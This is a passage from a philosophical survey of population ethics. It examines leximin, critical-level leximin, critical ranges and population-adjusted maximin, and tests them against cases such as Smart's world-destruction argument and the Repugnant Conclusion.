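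*Intertemporal Social Evaluation* states a version for a fixed population. Suppose some people die before a certain period in both of two alternatives, and each has the same birth date, length of life and lifetime welfare in both. The ranking of the two alternatives must then not depend on those people's levels of welfare. The argument is that decisions should not depend on the welfare of people who are long dead. Information about their lives is also hard to get, as Blackorby and colleagues point out in defending a related axiom.

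In one example, a parent can either spend resources on a disabled child or have a second child and spend them on that one. The first choice gives the parent 6 and the child 5. The second gives the parent 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The only other person who ever lives is the Greek mathematician Euclid. If Euclid's welfare was 4, average welfare is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so average utilitarianism favours having only one. If his welfare was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so it favours having the second child.

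Some of the extensions of leximin from the previous section also make the answer depend on Euclid:

- Naive leximin favours having one child at either level. With Euclid at −10, it compares (−10, 5, 6) with (−10, 0, 6, 6), and 5 exceeds 0 at the second rank.
- Bossert's maximin favours having one child if Euclid had 4, but ranks the options as equally good if he had −10, since he is then the worst-off person in both.
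- Relative leximin reverses its verdict, just as average utilitarianism does. If Euclid had −10, a second child reduces the share of people at his level.

Maximin would be almost useless if we counted the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, including people already dead. If the worst life in history had a welfare of −1,000, maximin would rank all our options as equally good unless one of them led to an even worse life. Leximin avoids this problem because that person is the worst off under both options being compared, so it compares the next worst off.

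Naive leximin always satisfies the axiom, even when populations differ in size, if ties go to the shorter list. It can violate the axiom under the moderate tie rule, which compares an extra person with zero. Suppose we can add someone at 10 to two people at 8 and 9. If Euclid had 5, the lists (5, 8, 9) and (5, 8, 9, 10) agree until the shorter one ends, and the addition is an improvement because 10 is above zero. If he had 12, we compare (8, 9, 12) with (8, 9, 10, 12), and the addition makes things worse because 10 is below 12 at the third rank. This is a real disadvantage of the moderate tie rule, which seemed clearly preferable earlier.

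The axiom concerns only people whose lives are already over and were the same in both alternatives, so it does not amount to leaving the dead out. When someone is deciding whether to kill Dora, her life ends now in one alternative and continues in the other, so the difference between 20 and 35 counts in full. Once she is dead, she is in the same position as Euclid, and later choices should not depend on whether her life had a welfare of 20 or 35. A snapshot count includes her in one alternative and omits her from the other, which makes her death look like a gain.

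Blackorby and colleagues also stress that history matters for people who are alive. Suppose a treatment would add 15 units of well-being to the life of either of two patients, one of whom has had 20 units so far and the other 50. Leximin gives the treatment to the patient who has had 20. If the past were ignored, the two patients would look the same.

Taken alone, the axiom is weak. Its formal statement assumes that everyone else is born in the given period or later, so it has no force when generations overlap. It becomes much stronger if we also assume that only lifetime welfare matters and not when people live. We can then replace any living person whom a choice doesn't affect with someone who had the same welfare long ago, and the ranking must be independent of that person too. Together with anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity, this leaves only rules that apply some increasing function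 to each person's welfare and add up the results. Leximin escapes this conclusion because it is not continuous. (With Hammond Equity among the axioms, the route leads to critical-level leximin, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) show in *Leximin population ethics*.)

### A ruler who could painlessly destroy humanity

R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, argues against the view that we should minimise suffering, which he attributes to Karl Popper. He describes a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism therefore gives the ruler a duty to use it. Smart considers this wicked. He adds that the same reasoning makes a painless murder good for the victim, since it spares him his future toothaches and illnesses.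 Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own view that no amount of good can make up for certain evils.

Smart's remark about murder doesn't apply to leximin when it compares lifetime welfare, because lifetime welfare includes happiness as well as suffering. Suppose the people now alive will have lifetime welfare of 35, 60 and 70 if humanity continues, and 20, 40 and 50 if the ruler uses the weapon. Using it is clearly worse for them.

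But the weapon also prevents future people from existing. If two more people would live later, at 10 and 80, the comparison is between (10, 35, 60, 70, 80) without the weapon and (20, 40, 50) with it, and naive leximin favours using the weapon because 20 exceeds 10. If the worse-off future person would be at 25 instead, it favours letting humanity continue. The verdict depends on whether even one future life would be worse than the worst life the weapon cuts short, which is more likely the longer humanity's future would be.

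Smart mentions the unborn only in a footnote, where he wonders whether depriving them of conscious experience would be wrong, and so a reason not to use the weapon. But under naive leximin, if everyone now alive would lose by dying, the unborn provide the only reason to use it.

Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism by arguing that its rivals face similar objections. Traditional utilitarianism, for example, implies that it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with others if doing so would make total welfare even slightly greater. Leximin with a lifetime count does better because the victims remain on the list. If the three people above are killed and a hundred others are created at 80, the lowest lifetime welfare is 20, compared with 35 if the three live on and nobody worse off comes after them. Under leximin, the replacement is an improvement only if the future would otherwise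 contain a life below 20.

He also argues that killing to prevent something bad, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, is less objectionable than killing to create happiness. A defender of naive leximin could use this argument if the weapon prevented a life of agony, but in the example it prevents a life at 10, which is worth living, so the killing doesn't prevent anything bad.

Other defences are practical. Sentient life might evolve again, or wild animals might take humanity's place and suffer more. Knutsson thinks such points help traditional utilitarianism no more than negative utilitarianism, and they don't affect Smart's case if the weapon works as he describes. Some utilitarians reply that people should cultivate dispositions against killing. Knutsson finds this unsatisfactory because killing everyone could still be the right act by the utilitarian standard. Naive leximin would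 likewise still rank the destruction as better. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) instead revises negative utilitarianism's theory of value, basing it on needs so that the theory doesn't require ending all sentient life.

Knutsson believes that no experience is better than neutral. If he is right, nobody's remaining years could be worth more than zero. A painless death could then never lower anyone's lifetime welfare, so counting welfare over whole lifetimes would not protect the living either. Most people would reject this view, but it shows that the case against killing Dora depends on her remaining years being worth more than zero.

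In one of Knutsson's examples, the world has become a paradise, apart from some mild and brief suffering, and someone can kill everyone painlessly. Negative utilitarianism implies that this would be right. Suppose everyone now alive will have a lifetime welfare of 100 and everyone in the future will have 99. Leximin applied to lifetime welfare then implies that the killing would be wrong, because it would leave the youngest children with almost nothing. But if the present generation could instead live out their lives and have no children, naive leximin would favour that, because the lowest lifetime welfare would be 100 rather than 99.

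Knutsson notes that much of the force of the world-destruction argument comes from the violence it describes. A generation that chooses not to have children commits no violence and perhaps violates no one's rights. Anyone who objects to naive leximin in this case has to say that it would be a loss if billions of excellent lives never took place.

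## Critical-level leximin

Naive leximin ranks outcomes as if everyone who never lives were infinitely well off, so it favours a childless generation at 100 over billions of later lives at 99. The most direct repair is to replace infinity with an ordinary welfare level. In 1996 Blackorby and colleagues proposed a rule that does this, critical-level leximin, which assigns one fixed level c to every missing person in every comparison.

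### Filling up the smaller group

When two groups are the same size, critical-level leximin is just leximin. When one is smaller, the rule has two steps:

1. Add imaginary people at level c to the smaller group until the groups are the same size.
2. Compare the two lists by leximin.

If c is 0, comparing (8, 9) with (2, 8, 9) means comparing (0, 8, 9) with (2, 8, 9). A's 2 is higher than 0, so it is better that A exists. If c is 5, the first list becomes (5, 8, 9), and 5 is higher than A's 2, so it is better that A does not exist. If c is 2, the lists are identical and the outcomes are equally good. The imaginary people only make the lists comparable, and the rule does not imply that someone who never lives has any welfare.

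Adding the same number of imaginary people to both groups doesn't change their ranking, because leximin ignores anyone who is equally well off in both outcomes. We can therefore fill up any number of groups to the size of the largest and rank them all at once, which keeps the rule consistent. The rule can also rank an outcome with nobody in it, which maximin could not compare with anything. With c at 5, (2, 8, 9), (8, 9), (9) and nobody become (2, 8, 9), (5, 8, 9), (5, 5, 9) and (5, 5, 5). The best outcome is (8, 9), followed by (9), then nobody, then (2, 8, 9). With c at 0, the order from best to worst is (2, 8, 9), (8, 9), (9) and nobody, the same as under total utilitarianism.

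### The axioms behind the rule

Kamaga (2017), in *Infinite-horizon critical-level leximin principles*, extends the rule to endless series of generations. For finite populations he relies on a theorem from a 2005 book by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, which derives the rule from five axioms. Three of them are anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond Equity, which together lead to leximin for groups of any given size. The other two concern groups of different sizes:

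- Weak existence of critical levels: for at least one population, there is some welfare level at which adding a person leaves the outcome exactly as good as before.
- Existence independence: adding the same people to two outcomes never changes how the outcomes compare.

(The 1996 paper relied on Independence of the Utilities of the Dead where Kamaga uses existence independence.)

The first of these axioms requires a critical level for only one population, but existence independence extends that level to every population. Suppose adding someone at 5 to (8, 9) leaves the outcome equally good. If we add any other population, such as (20, 30), to both sides, existence independence implies that (8, 9, 20, 30) and (5, 8, 9, 20, 30) are equally good. By the same axiom, we can then remove the people at 8 and 9 from both sides. So (20, 30) and (5, 20, 30) are equally good, which makes 5 a critical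 level for (20, 30) too.

Strong Pareto ensures there is only one critical level, because adding someone at 6 is better than adding someone at 5. Every comparison between groups of different sizes then reduces to one between groups of the same size, which leximin ranks.

Naive leximin satisfies four of the five axioms if it breaks ties in favor of the shorter list. It violates only the weak existence of critical levels, because adding anyone then makes the outcome worse. Relative leximin, which copies both groups until they are the same size, violates only existence independence. It ranks one person at 8 as equal to two at 8, and likewise at 9. Under existence independence, 8 and 9 would then both have to be critical levels for every population, which strong Pareto rules out.

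Hammond Equity is the only one of the five axioms that favours the worse-off. Kamaga notes that replacing it with a form of continuity leads to critical-level generalised utilitarianism, the family of rules that Subramanian examined. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, had already derived that family using Independence of the Utilities of the Dead. A fixed critical level is therefore compatible with very different views about priority for the worse-off, so rejecting leximin is no reason to reject critical levels.

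### When one person's absence is better

If everyone else would have the same welfare with or without a person, critical-level leximin ranks her absence as better exactly when her own welfare, a, would be below c. If she never exists, the rule puts c in her place, so the two lists differ only in whether that entry is a or c. By strong Pareto, the list with the higher entry is better, whatever the welfare of the others.

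Under naive leximin, by contrast, removing anyone below the top level is an improvement. If c is 5, removing A from (2, 8, 9) is still an improvement under critical-level leximin, but removing B makes things worse, because we then compare (2, 5, 9) with (2, 8, 9), and 5 is lower than B's 8.

Critical-level leximin also ranks helping a person above her absence in more cases than naive leximin does. Naive leximin ranks A's absence above raising A from 2 to 8.9. With c at 5, raising A to 4 still ranks below her absence, but raising her to 6 ranks above it. More generally, any help that lifts a person above c ranks above her never having lived.

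The change matters for Dora, who would have a lifetime welfare of 35 if she lived out her life and 20 if someone killed her. On a lifetime count, her early death is worse than her full life at any critical level, since she exists in both outcomes. The critical level determines only where her never living falls in the order:

- With c at 5, never living comes last.
- With c at 25, it comes between her full life and her early death.
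- With c at 40, it comes first, as it does under naive leximin.

A critical level gives some protection even on a snapshot count. If c is 5, the rule compares (5, 60, 70) if Dora is killed with (35, 60, 70) if she lives, so killing her no longer looks like an improvement. Killing someone whose lifetime welfare would be 2 still looks like one, so a critical level does not remove the need to count whole lives.

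### How one person can outweigh a billion

Suppose k extra people could exist, and everyone else would be equally well off either way. The others then don't affect the comparison, so leximin compares the levels of the k people with k copies of c, starting with the worst-off person. If that person would be below c, it is better that none of the k people exist, however well off the rest of the group would be. If nobody would be below c and at least one person would be above it, it is better that the group exists.

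With c at 0, a future containing a billion people at 80 and one person at −1 is worse than no future. The rule compares (−1, 80, 80, …) with (0, 0, 0, …) and ranks the first lower because −1 is less than 0. The ranking would be the same if the billion people were at 8,000, or if the one person were at −0.01.

Adding the billion people without the person at −1 would be a great improvement. Even if that person already existed, adding each of the others would make things better. But a billion such improvements do not make up for adding one person at −1. Under total utilitarianism, this future has a value of almost 80 billion.

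The problem comes from leximin's ranking of groups of the same size, which also puts a billion and one people at 0 above a billion people at 80 and one at −1. A critical level lets us compare groups of different sizes, but the worst-off still get absolute priority. Arrhenius's objection that, under leximin, no number of great losses could outweigh a slight gain for one person therefore applies here too.

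Large populations are very likely to contain at least one life below zero. Even if only one life in a million is that bad, a billion lives will include about a thousand of them. With c at 0, critical-level leximin therefore implies that one couple who have a child will very probably make things better, but that a billion couples who each have a child will almost certainly make things worse together. It would almost certainly favour the present generation having no descendants, assuming that generation would be equally well off without them.

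In the earlier example of the ruler with the weapon, naive leximin favoured using it because one future person would have only 10. With c at 5, we compare (10, 35, 60, 70, 80) without the weapon and (5, 5, 20, 40, 50) with it, so it is better for humanity to continue. But if the worse-off future person would have 4 instead of 10, using the weapon is better again, even though everyone now alive would lose many good years to prevent one life that is worth living.

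For lives above the critical level, critical-level leximin avoids Subramanian's despotic conclusion. Set c at 1 and compare again a group of one person at 1.1 and nine at 10 against a single person at 1.2. The rule adds nine people at 1 to the single person's side, so the larger group is better. But if the worst-off member of the larger group were at 0.9 and the single person at 0.95, the rule would rank the single person higher, as Subramanian feared.

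### The Snobbish Conclusion

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* describes the same pattern with much better lives. Suppose we could add one person with an arbitrarily good life, together with any number of people whose lives are even better. The Snobbish Conclusion is that, for some existing population, this would make things worse. Yet the average person in that population is far worse off than any of the newcomers, and its best lives are only slightly better than the worst-off newcomer's.

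Weighted sums with shrinking weights imply this. Suppose each weight is half the one before, and the existing population has a million people at 1 and a hundred at 91. The newcomers are one person at 90 and any number at 200. The people at 1 come first on the list and contribute the same amount with or without the newcomers, so we can leave them out and set the next weight to 1. Before the addition, the hundred people at 91 contribute almost 182. Afterwards, the person at 90 takes the first of their places and contributes 90. The people at 91 each move down a place, which halves their contribution to almost 91. Those at 200 come so far down the list that they add practically nothing. The total falls from about 182 to about 181, so the addition makes things worse.

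Critical-level leximin with c set at 91, the highest level in the existing population, gives the same result because one newcomer is below c. The paper says this conclusion "seems crazy to us".

Part of the paper's objection is that the verdict depends on how many slightly better lives already exist. This doesn't apply to a rule with a fixed c, because existing lives then make no difference. The other part, that no number of excellent lives can make up for one life just below the threshold, applies in full. How bad this seems depends on c. If c is 0, a defender could point out that many people would take a life of suffering very seriously, even in an otherwise wonderful future. The implication is much harder to defend if c is 91 and the life is at 90.

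### Crowding just above the critical level

Lowering c reduces the number of people whose absence counts as a gain, but it creates a different problem. With c at 5, three people at 5.1 are better than two people at 100:

1. Adding someone at 5 to (100, 100) makes things neither better nor worse, so (100, 100) is as good as (5, 100, 100).
2. Leximin ranks (5.1, 5.1, 5.1) above (5, 100, 100), because 5.1 is higher than 5.

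In the second step, a gain of 0.1 to an imaginary person outweighs a loss of 94.9 to each of the two others. By the same reasoning, ten billion and one people at 5.1 are better than ten billion at 100. Zuber considers this a serious drawback of critical-level leximin and cites it as a reason to look for a different rule.

The change can also be repeated. Four people at 5.05 are better than three at 5.1, and five at 5.01 are better than four at 5.05. As long as everyone stays above 5, adding one more person always outweighs a fall in everyone's welfare.

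In one respect, this is more extreme than the Repugnant Conclusion, which under total utilitarianism requires a much larger population. Critical-level utilitarianism can also prefer a population just above c to a smaller one that is much better off, but only if the first is many times larger. If c is 5, two people at 100 contribute 190 and each person at 5.1 contributes 0.1, so it takes more than 1,900 people at 5.1 to outweigh the two. Outweighing ten billion people at 100 would take more than 9.5 trillion. Under critical-level leximin, the population at 5.1 needs only one more person than the population at 100 in both cases.

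In another respect it is less extreme, because with c at 5 the people in the larger population have lives above 5, rather than lives barely worth living. Kamaga, following the philosopher John Broome, calls this version the weak repugnant conclusion. If c is 0 or lower, the full Repugnant Conclusion follows, and one extra person is still enough. In Kamaga's version for endless series of generations, one extra person in each generation has the same effect. If c is positive, the rule avoids the full Repugnant Conclusion, because a population at c is better than any larger population whose members are all below c.

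Other rules face a similar conflict. Blackorby and colleagues prove that, given anonymity and two weak assumptions, a ranking cannot avoid the Repugnant Conclusion if it always counts adding a worthwhile life as an improvement. The first assumption is that more wellbeing is better when everyone is equally well off. The second is that an equal distribution is at least as good as an unequal one with the same total.

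Suppose ten people have 100. Adding 981 people at 1 makes things better. The average is now just under 2, so sharing the total equally makes things no worse, and giving everyone exactly 2 is better still. So 991 people at 2 are better than ten people at 100. Under leximin, one extra person is enough, as in the earlier argument from Mere Addition.

Any finite critical level therefore leads to crowding at some level. If adding a person at c is neutral, leximin requires everyone else to give up whatever they have above c to raise that person slightly. Naive leximin avoids this only because it has no level at which adding a person is always neutral.

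### Choosing the critical level

The value of c determines where each problem appears. The last row of this table gives naive leximin with ties going to the shorter list, which is equivalent to an infinite critical level.

| Critical level | Adding someone at 2 | Adding a billion people at 80 and one at 20 | Three equally well-off people outweigh two at 100 if each has more than |
|---|---|---|---|
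| −2 | better | better | −2 |
| 0 | better | better | 0 |
| 5 | worse | better | 5 |
| 50 | worse | worse | 50 |
| infinite | worse | worse | 100 |

Negative critical levels are hard to defend. With c at −2, adding someone at −1 is an improvement, even though that person's life is not worth living. Kamaga also shows that, with a negative level, a population in which every life is bad can be better than one in which every life is good. Two people at −1 are better than one person at 2, because adding a person at the critical level to the smaller population gives (−2, 2), where the worst-off person is below −1. If c is 0 or higher, any population in which every life is worth living is better than any population in which every life is below neutral.

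Like naive leximin, critical-level leximin avoids the Sadistic Conclusion as long as c is at least 0. This is an advantage over critical-level utilitarianism, which implies that conclusion when c is positive.

The choice of c is a dilemma, because a low c permits crowding at a lower level, while a high c favours the absence of more people, any one of whom can outweigh any number of others. Raising c from 5 to 50 makes the crowding less disturbing, since three people at 50.1 all have fairly good lives. But adding a life at 49 is then bad, even along with a billion lives at 100.

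Blackorby and colleagues accept a positive critical level. They give up the principle that adding a worthwhile life is always an improvement, because it would lead to the Repugnant Conclusion and seems to assume that people who never exist have interests. They find the Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable because it ranks mass poverty above very good lives for fewer people. This suggests replying to the crowding objection that if c is the level of a decent life, a population crowded just above c isn't in mass poverty, so preferring it isn't repugnant.

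The reply works quite well for critical-level utilitarianism, where huge numbers of decent lives replace a smaller number of excellent ones, but it is less convincing for leximin. Even if a life at 50.1 is decent, it is hard to believe that ten billion people should each give up half their welfare so that one more person can exist at 50.1. The objection is that the sacrifice is too large for so small an increase in population, and it applies for any c below the welfare level of the excellent lives.

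The exact value of c also matters far more under leximin than under utilitarianism. Suppose we add a billion people at 80 and one at 5.01. Under critical-level utilitarianism, the addition is worth about 75 billion if c is 5, and raising c to 5.02 reduces this by about 20 million, less than a thousandth. Under critical-level leximin, the addition is an improvement if c is 5 but makes things worse if c is 5.02. Anyone using the rule to decide whether a large population should exist would therefore need to know c with a precision that seems unattainable.

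The 1996 paper also describes positional-extension leximin, a rival in which the critical level can vary with the population. Blackorby and colleagues argue that a fixed level is ethically more attractive.

### A range of critical levels

If no single critical level is convincing, one option is to use several at once. Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* defines critical-range views as those on which adding someone within a certain range of welfare makes the new population incommensurable with the original, meaning that it is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. These views give up the assumption, shared by all the rules so far, that any two outcomes can be ranked.

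*The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) traces the motivation to what Broome calls the intuition of neutrality. Many people think that adding a person is often ethically neutral at more than one level of welfare. If adding someone at 10 and adding the same person at 20 both left an outcome exactly as good as before, strong Pareto would be violated, since 20 is better for that person than 10. There is no contradiction if each addition instead makes the outcome incommensurable with the original.

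The paper compares two utilitarian versions, which differ only in how they treat people exactly at the ends of an interval of critical levels. In critical-band utilitarianism, one outcome is at least as good as another of a different size if it is at least as good for every critical level in the interval. Critical-range utilitarianism requires it to be better for every level in the interval. If the interval runs from 0 to 2, including both ends, adding someone at 2 improves the outcome under the first version, but under the second the outcomes with and without that person are incommensurable.

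Bossert and colleagues show that their results also hold for prioritarian rules, which add up welfare after giving extra weight to low levels. There seems to be no published leximin version, but one is easy to construct. It would rank one outcome above another if critical-level leximin does so for every c in the range, and leave the two unranked if the rankings for different values of c conflict. Raising c can only improve the ranking of the smaller population, so it is enough to check the two ends of the range.

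Their more general results on intervals would apply to it, because these do not assume utilitarianism. The results cover any ranking that is transitive and never counts a gain as making things worse. In such a ranking, if the levels that leave an addition unranked are the same for every population, and there are at least two of them, they form an unbroken interval.

With a range from 0 to 50, the leximin version gives these verdicts:

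- Adding A at 2 to (8, 9) is neither better nor worse, because c at 0 favours it and c at 50 opposes it.
- Three people at 5.1 no longer outweigh two at 100. With c at 0 they are better, but with c at 50 they are worse.
- Three people at 50.1 still outweigh two at 100, since they do so at both ends of the range.
- A billion people at 80 and one at −1 are still worse than nobody, because −1 is below both ends.

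The range improves on a single level. With c at 0, crowding starts just above zero, and with c at 50, the absence of many people with good lives counts as a gain. The range avoids both problems. But a future with even one life below neutral is still worse than no future, and one extra person is still enough for crowding just above 50.

We could also extend the range downwards, say to −50, so that a life at −1 no longer makes a whole future worse than nothing. But then adding someone at −40 to an otherwise unaffected population would not make things worse, which violates the negative mere addition principle.

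The range also causes a more serious problem under leximin than under utilitarianism. Suppose we add A at 2 to (8, 9) and also improve the lives of B and C. Under critical-range utilitarianism with a range from 0 to 50, adding A contributes between −48 and 2, so the change is an improvement if B and C gain more than 48 between them. Under the leximin version, the outcomes remain incommensurable even if B and C each gain a million. With c at 50, (2, 1000008, 1000009) is worse than (8, 9, 50) because 2 is below 8, but with c at 0 it is better than (0, 8, 9) because 2 is above 0.

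Large losses can go uncounted in the same way. If B falls from 8 to 1 when A is added, the new outcome is (1, 2, 9). It is better than (8, 9) with c at 0, because 1 is higher than 0, but worse with c at 50. The rule therefore does not rule out adding A at B's expense, even though B loses almost everything that makes B's life good.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga's *Population ethics with thresholds* (2025) proposes a more flexible way of leaving comparisons open. It keeps a single critical level but requires the difference in value between two outcomes to reach a threshold before ranking them, and the threshold depends on the difference in population size. For example, critical-band utilitarianism with a band from 0 to 2 is equivalent to a critical level of 1 and a threshold of 1 for each extra person. Another version uses the same threshold for any number of extra people. These rules compare groups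 of the same size by total welfare. They would be difficult to adapt to leximin, because a threshold requires a numerical value for each outcome, and no assignment of such values can reproduce leximin's ranking.

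## Critical levels that depend on the population

With a fixed critical level of 5, ten billion people at 100 rank below ten billion and one people at 5.1. One response is to let the critical level rise with the welfare of the people who already exist. If adding someone to ten billion people at 100 is neutral only when the new person has 99, then lowering everyone else to 5.1 to add one more person at that level is no longer an improvement.

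A rule whose critical levels depend on the population must violate existence independence, the axiom that extends a critical level from one population to every other. Without this axiom, whether someone's existence makes things better can depend on people who are unaffected by it.

### Filling up a group from its own members

The 1996 paper that introduced critical-level leximin also describes positional-extension leximin, whose critical level can vary. According to Asheim and Zuber, that rule is related to the version of leximin that Arrhenius discusses, here called naive leximin. An exact definition of a rule of this kind, with a critical level c, appears in Asheim and Zuber's *Escaping the Repugnant Conclusion* (2012):

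1. Compare the two lists rank by rank from the bottom, as far as the shorter list goes. The lowest rank at which they differ decides.
2. If they don't differ, compare the people left over in the longer list with c. The longer list is better if none of them is below c and at least one is above it, worse if any of them is below c, and equally good if they are all at c.

With c at 0, this is naive leximin with the moderate tie rule. Changing c makes little difference, because c matters only when the shorter list runs out. Adding a person makes things worse unless that person is at least as well off as the best-off existing person and at or above c. For (8, 9) with c at 5, the added person must reach 9. The required level therefore does depend on the population, but it is tied to the best-off member, which is the most demanding choice.

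A less demanding option is to fill up the smaller group with imaginary people, as critical-level leximin does, but to calculate their level from the group's own members. Arlegi, Ballester and colleagues (2000), in *Variable population egalitarian ethics and the critical-level*, prove that this makes the ranking intransitive if the critical level is strictly monotonic, which roughly means that it rises whenever anyone's welfare rises. They find that the problem disappears if one requires only weak monotonicity, which allows the level to stay the same when someone's welfare rises, but not to fall.

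The average is strictly monotonic in this sense, and it leads to a cycle:

- (3, 10, 11) is better than (3, 9, 18), because 10 exceeds 9 at the second rank.
- (3, 9, 18) has an average of 10, so it is exactly as good as (3, 9, 10, 18).
- (3, 9, 10, 18) is better than (3, 10, 11). The average of (3, 10, 11) is 8, so we compare (3, 9, 10, 18) with (3, 8, 10, 11), and 9 exceeds 8.

The problem comes from the person at 18. When the groups are the same size, this person's high welfare doesn't affect the leximin ranking, because the comparison is settled at the second rank. But that welfare also raises the average, which raises the level of an imaginary person near the bottom of the list, where leximin gives priority.

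The lowest welfare level in a group is only weakly monotonic, since raising anyone else's welfare leaves it unchanged. Using it as the critical level gives a consistent ranking, which is the leximin counterpart of Bossert's maximin. The group (8, 9) then counts as (8, 8, 9), so removing A from (2, 8, 9) is still an improvement. Removing B is not, because (2, 9) counts as (2, 2, 9). In general, removing someone is an improvement only if that person is worse off than everyone else. Crowding also disappears, since two people at 100 count as three at 100 when we compare them with three at 5.1.

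This rule improves on naive leximin, but it still ranks A's absence above raising her to 7.9, and one person at 9 above ten billion people at 8.9. It also counts adding someone at −5 to a population of one person at −10 as an improvement, because −5 is above the critical level of −10.

### Weighting the minimum by population size

Zuber proposes population-adjusted maximin, which gives larger groups more weight. Each outcome receives a score based on its lowest welfare level and its population size n:

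- If the lowest level is zero or below, the score is that level.
- If the lowest level is above zero, the score is that level multiplied by a weight kₙ.

The weight for one person is 1, and the weights never fall as the population grows. In one of Zuber's examples, the weight for n people is kₙ = (1 − θⁿ)/(1 − θ) for some θ between 0 and 1. When θ is 0.5, the weights are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2.

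With these weights, (2, 8, 9) scores 1.75 × 2 = 3.5, (8, 9) scores 1.5 × 8 = 12, and (9) scores 9. Removing A is therefore an improvement, but removing B as well would make things worse. If A has 7 instead of 2, the three people score 12.25, so raising her to 7 is better than removing her, which is not the case under naive leximin.

To find the exact threshold, suppose the lowest level among n people is a and the next lowest is b, which is above zero. Without the worst-off person, the score is kₙ₋₁ × b. With that person, it is kₙ × a if a is positive. The person's absence is therefore better exactly when

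a < (kₙ₋₁/kₙ) × b.

The same condition covers cases where a is zero or negative, since the score without the person is then higher. For A, the threshold is (1.5/1.75) × 8, or about 6.86. Removing anyone but the worst-off person never raises the score, because the minimum stays the same and the weight doesn't rise.

Zuber derives the rule by adding two axioms to maximin for groups of the same size. The first requires every population to have a critical level of at least zero. The second, ratio-scale invariance, requires the ranking to stay the same when everyone's welfare is multiplied by the same positive number. Applying critical levels repeatedly gives a level at which three people are exactly as good as one person at 1. If that level is 4/7, then by ratio-scale invariance three people at 4 are as good as one person at 7, and the same ratio holds at every positive level. One number therefore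 determines how any three people compare with a single person, and the weight, 1.75, is 1 divided by 4/7.

The first axiom is also why negative minimums have no weights. If the worst-off person has −5, adding someone at a critical level of zero or more leaves the minimum at −5. A larger group with that minimum must then be exactly as good as the smaller one.

Ratio-scale invariance assumes that ratios of welfare levels are meaningful, whereas d'Aspremont and Gevers derived leximin using only comparisons of levels. Zuber already compares the sizes of gains and losses in his argument for maximin, so he can consistently say that adding A's life is bad because it falls far below the others.

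### Why the protection disappears in large populations

The ratio kₙ₋₁/kₙ sets the threshold for removal and also determines how much welfare it is worth sacrificing to add a person. If n − 1 people all have welfare b, they are exactly as good as n people who all have (kₙ₋₁/kₙ) × b. With a ratio of 0.9, it is better to keep someone at 91 per cent of the next-lowest level than to remove them, but it is also worth cutting everyone's welfare by 9 per cent to add one person at the resulting level. A lower ratio protects more people from removal and allows greater sacrifices for an extra life.

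The table shows the welfare level below which it is better for the worst-off person to be absent, when the next-lowest person has a welfare of 8. The first set of weights is the one with θ = 0.5. The second makes the weight equal to the population size, and the third doubles the weight with each extra person.

| Population size | Weights approaching 2 | Weight equal to n | Weight doubles each time |
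|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.33 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.86 | 5.33 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.99 | 7.2 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | almost exactly 8 | 7.99999 | 4 |
| Repugnant Conclusion | avoided | implied | implied |

Zuber proves that the rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if and only if the weights are bounded. For instance, if the weights stay below 2, any number of people at 75 score less than 150, which is the score of two people at 100. If the weights grow without limit, a large enough population at any positive level can exceed any given score.

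But bounded weights lose their protective effect as the population grows. A sequence that never falls and stays below some ceiling converges to a limit K, so the ratio kₙ₋₁/kₙ tends to 1. In a large population, the absence of a worst-off person who is even slightly below the next person then counts as an improvement, and the rule is almost the same as Bossert's maximin. By contrast, the fixed critical level of critical-level leximin protects anyone above it, no matter how many others exist.

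Giving up the bound is not enough to fix this. If the weight equals n, the ratio is (n − 1)/n, which also tends to 1, so the rule implies the Repugnant Conclusion and still offers almost no protection in a large population. Keeping the ratio below some fixed number less than 1 requires weights that grow at least exponentially, as in the last column, and this in effect brings back crowding. With the weights in that column, ten billion and one people at 50.1 are better than ten billion at 100, and so are ten billion and ten people at 0.1, because ten extra people multiply the weight by 1,024.

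If the rule counts everyone who ever lives, a single past life below neutral makes the minimum negative, so the weights never apply. The rule then ranks almost all our options as equally good, as ordinary maximin does.

### Which additions count as improvements

Zuber shows that population-adjusted maximin always avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. It violates Mere Addition, since adding A at 2 to (8, 9) lowers the score from 12 to 3.5. But it satisfies a weaker principle, that if nobody in the existing population has a life above neutral, adding someone who does never makes things worse.

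The rule also violates the negative mere addition principle. Adding someone at −5 to a person at −10 leaves the score at −10, so the addition is neutral. Zuber concedes that this is probably not a good feature, and he offers a leximin version that corrects it:

1. Multiply every positive level in each group by the weight for that group's size, and leave the other levels unchanged.
2. Fill up the smaller group with copies of its own highest adjusted level, or with zeros if nobody in it is above zero.
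3. Compare the two lists by leximin.

Adding someone at −5 to a person at −10 now makes things worse, because we compare (−10, −5) with (−10, 0). A's absence is still better, because we compare (3.5, 14, 15.75) with her and (12, 13.5, 13.5) without her. The leximin version also works better with a long history, since a very bad life that occurs in both outcomes no longer decides the comparison.

Neither version satisfies Independence of the Utilities of the Dead, however. Suppose B and C have 8 and 9, Euclid is the only other person who has ever lived, and we could add A at 2. The addition raises the population from three to four and the weight from 1.75 to 1.875. Under population-adjusted maximin:

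- If Euclid had 10, the score falls from 14 to 3.75, so adding A makes things worse.
- If he had 1, the score rises from 1.75 to 1.875, so adding A makes things better.
- If he had −10, the score doesn't change.

The leximin version changes only the last of these verdicts, from neutral to worse. It seems very odd that A's life should be worth creating if Euclid's was barely worth living, but not if Euclid's was much better or much worse.

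### Discounting by rank

Population-adjusted maximin ignores everyone except the worst-off person when it measures how well a group is doing. Rank-discounted utilitarianism, which Asheim and Zuber developed partly for evaluating climate policy, counts everyone but gives less weight to people higher up the list. An outcome's score is the sum, over all ranks r, of

βʳ × (u(xᵣ) − u(c)),

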